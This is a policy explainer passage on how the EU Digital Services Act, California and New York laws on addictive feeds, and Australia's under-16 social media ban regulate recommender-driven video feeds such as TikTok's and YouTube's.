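The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, such as YouTube and TikTok. Each year they must assess whether their design, including the recommender, could harm, for example, children's rights, mental wellbeing or elections. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

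A feed without profiling can still use popularity, language or the subject of the current video, but not a record of what the viewer has watched. Platforms don't have to make this feed the default. If few people change their settings, the option will have little effect on total viewing, and a feed of the most popular videos may not suit the people who choose it. Businesses also complain that "systemic risk" has no clear threshold. A platform can't easily tell in advance how much late-night viewing is too much.

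In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed the dangers of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also thought the company had paid too little attention to warning signs, such as how long children use the app at night, and that users could dismiss its screen-time reminders too easily. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings, which it can contest before any final decision.

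The Commission has to show that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly. Unlike K.G.M., it doesn't have to show that the company made a particular person ill. This standard suits harms that are small for each viewer but affect millions, but it also means a finding against a platform would not establish how much harm its design does.

In October 2024 the Commission took a more preliminary step with YouTube, asking the company for information about the criteria its recommender uses and the recommender's part in risks such as addictive behaviour and rabbit holes. Such a request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

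### American laws on addictive feeds

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 against giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. The term covers feeds that select or rank material using information about the user or their device, whether or not anyone is addicted. Search results and posts from accounts a teenager follows are generally still allowed. On YouTube, that would leave subscriptions and search largely intact but rule out most of the personalised home page.

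NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, challenged California's law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the ban on addictive feeds as a whole. The judges thought that whether a feed counts as protected expression could depend on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade group couldn't argue the point for all its members. They did block a separate rule about displaying like counts. Individual companies can still defend their own feeds, but doing so may require them to disclose more about how those feeds work.

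California's law initially applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, platforms must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages. Critics object that adults may then have to prove their age, and lose some anonymity, to get an ordinary feed. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules. The attorney general published a draft in September 2025.

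Experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram suggest that such laws could reduce the time teenagers spend on these apps, although neither experiment focused on teenagers. The laws would also remove useful personalisation. A 15-year-old who likes chemistry would have to search for videos about it or subscribe to the right channels. Parental consent will also be easier to obtain in some families than in others.

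### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, even if their parents consent. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no fines. The government first planned to exempt YouTube but later included it, though not the separate YouTube Kids app.

The law restricts accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without signing in. The recommender then has no account history to learn from, though it can still respond to what the child has just watched. YouTube objects that signed-out children also lose their parents' controls and the protections it gives teenagers, such as break reminders and autoplay being off by default. The objection is fair, but it would be stronger if YouTube had measured whether its reminders work. Other critics say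 age checks make mistakes, children will find ways round them, and isolated teenagers may lose contact with people who support them.

The minimum age also applies regardless of how someone uses an account. A 15-year-old who publishes her own animations loses her account, while Daniel, who is 16 and loses sleep watching videos in bed, could keep his.
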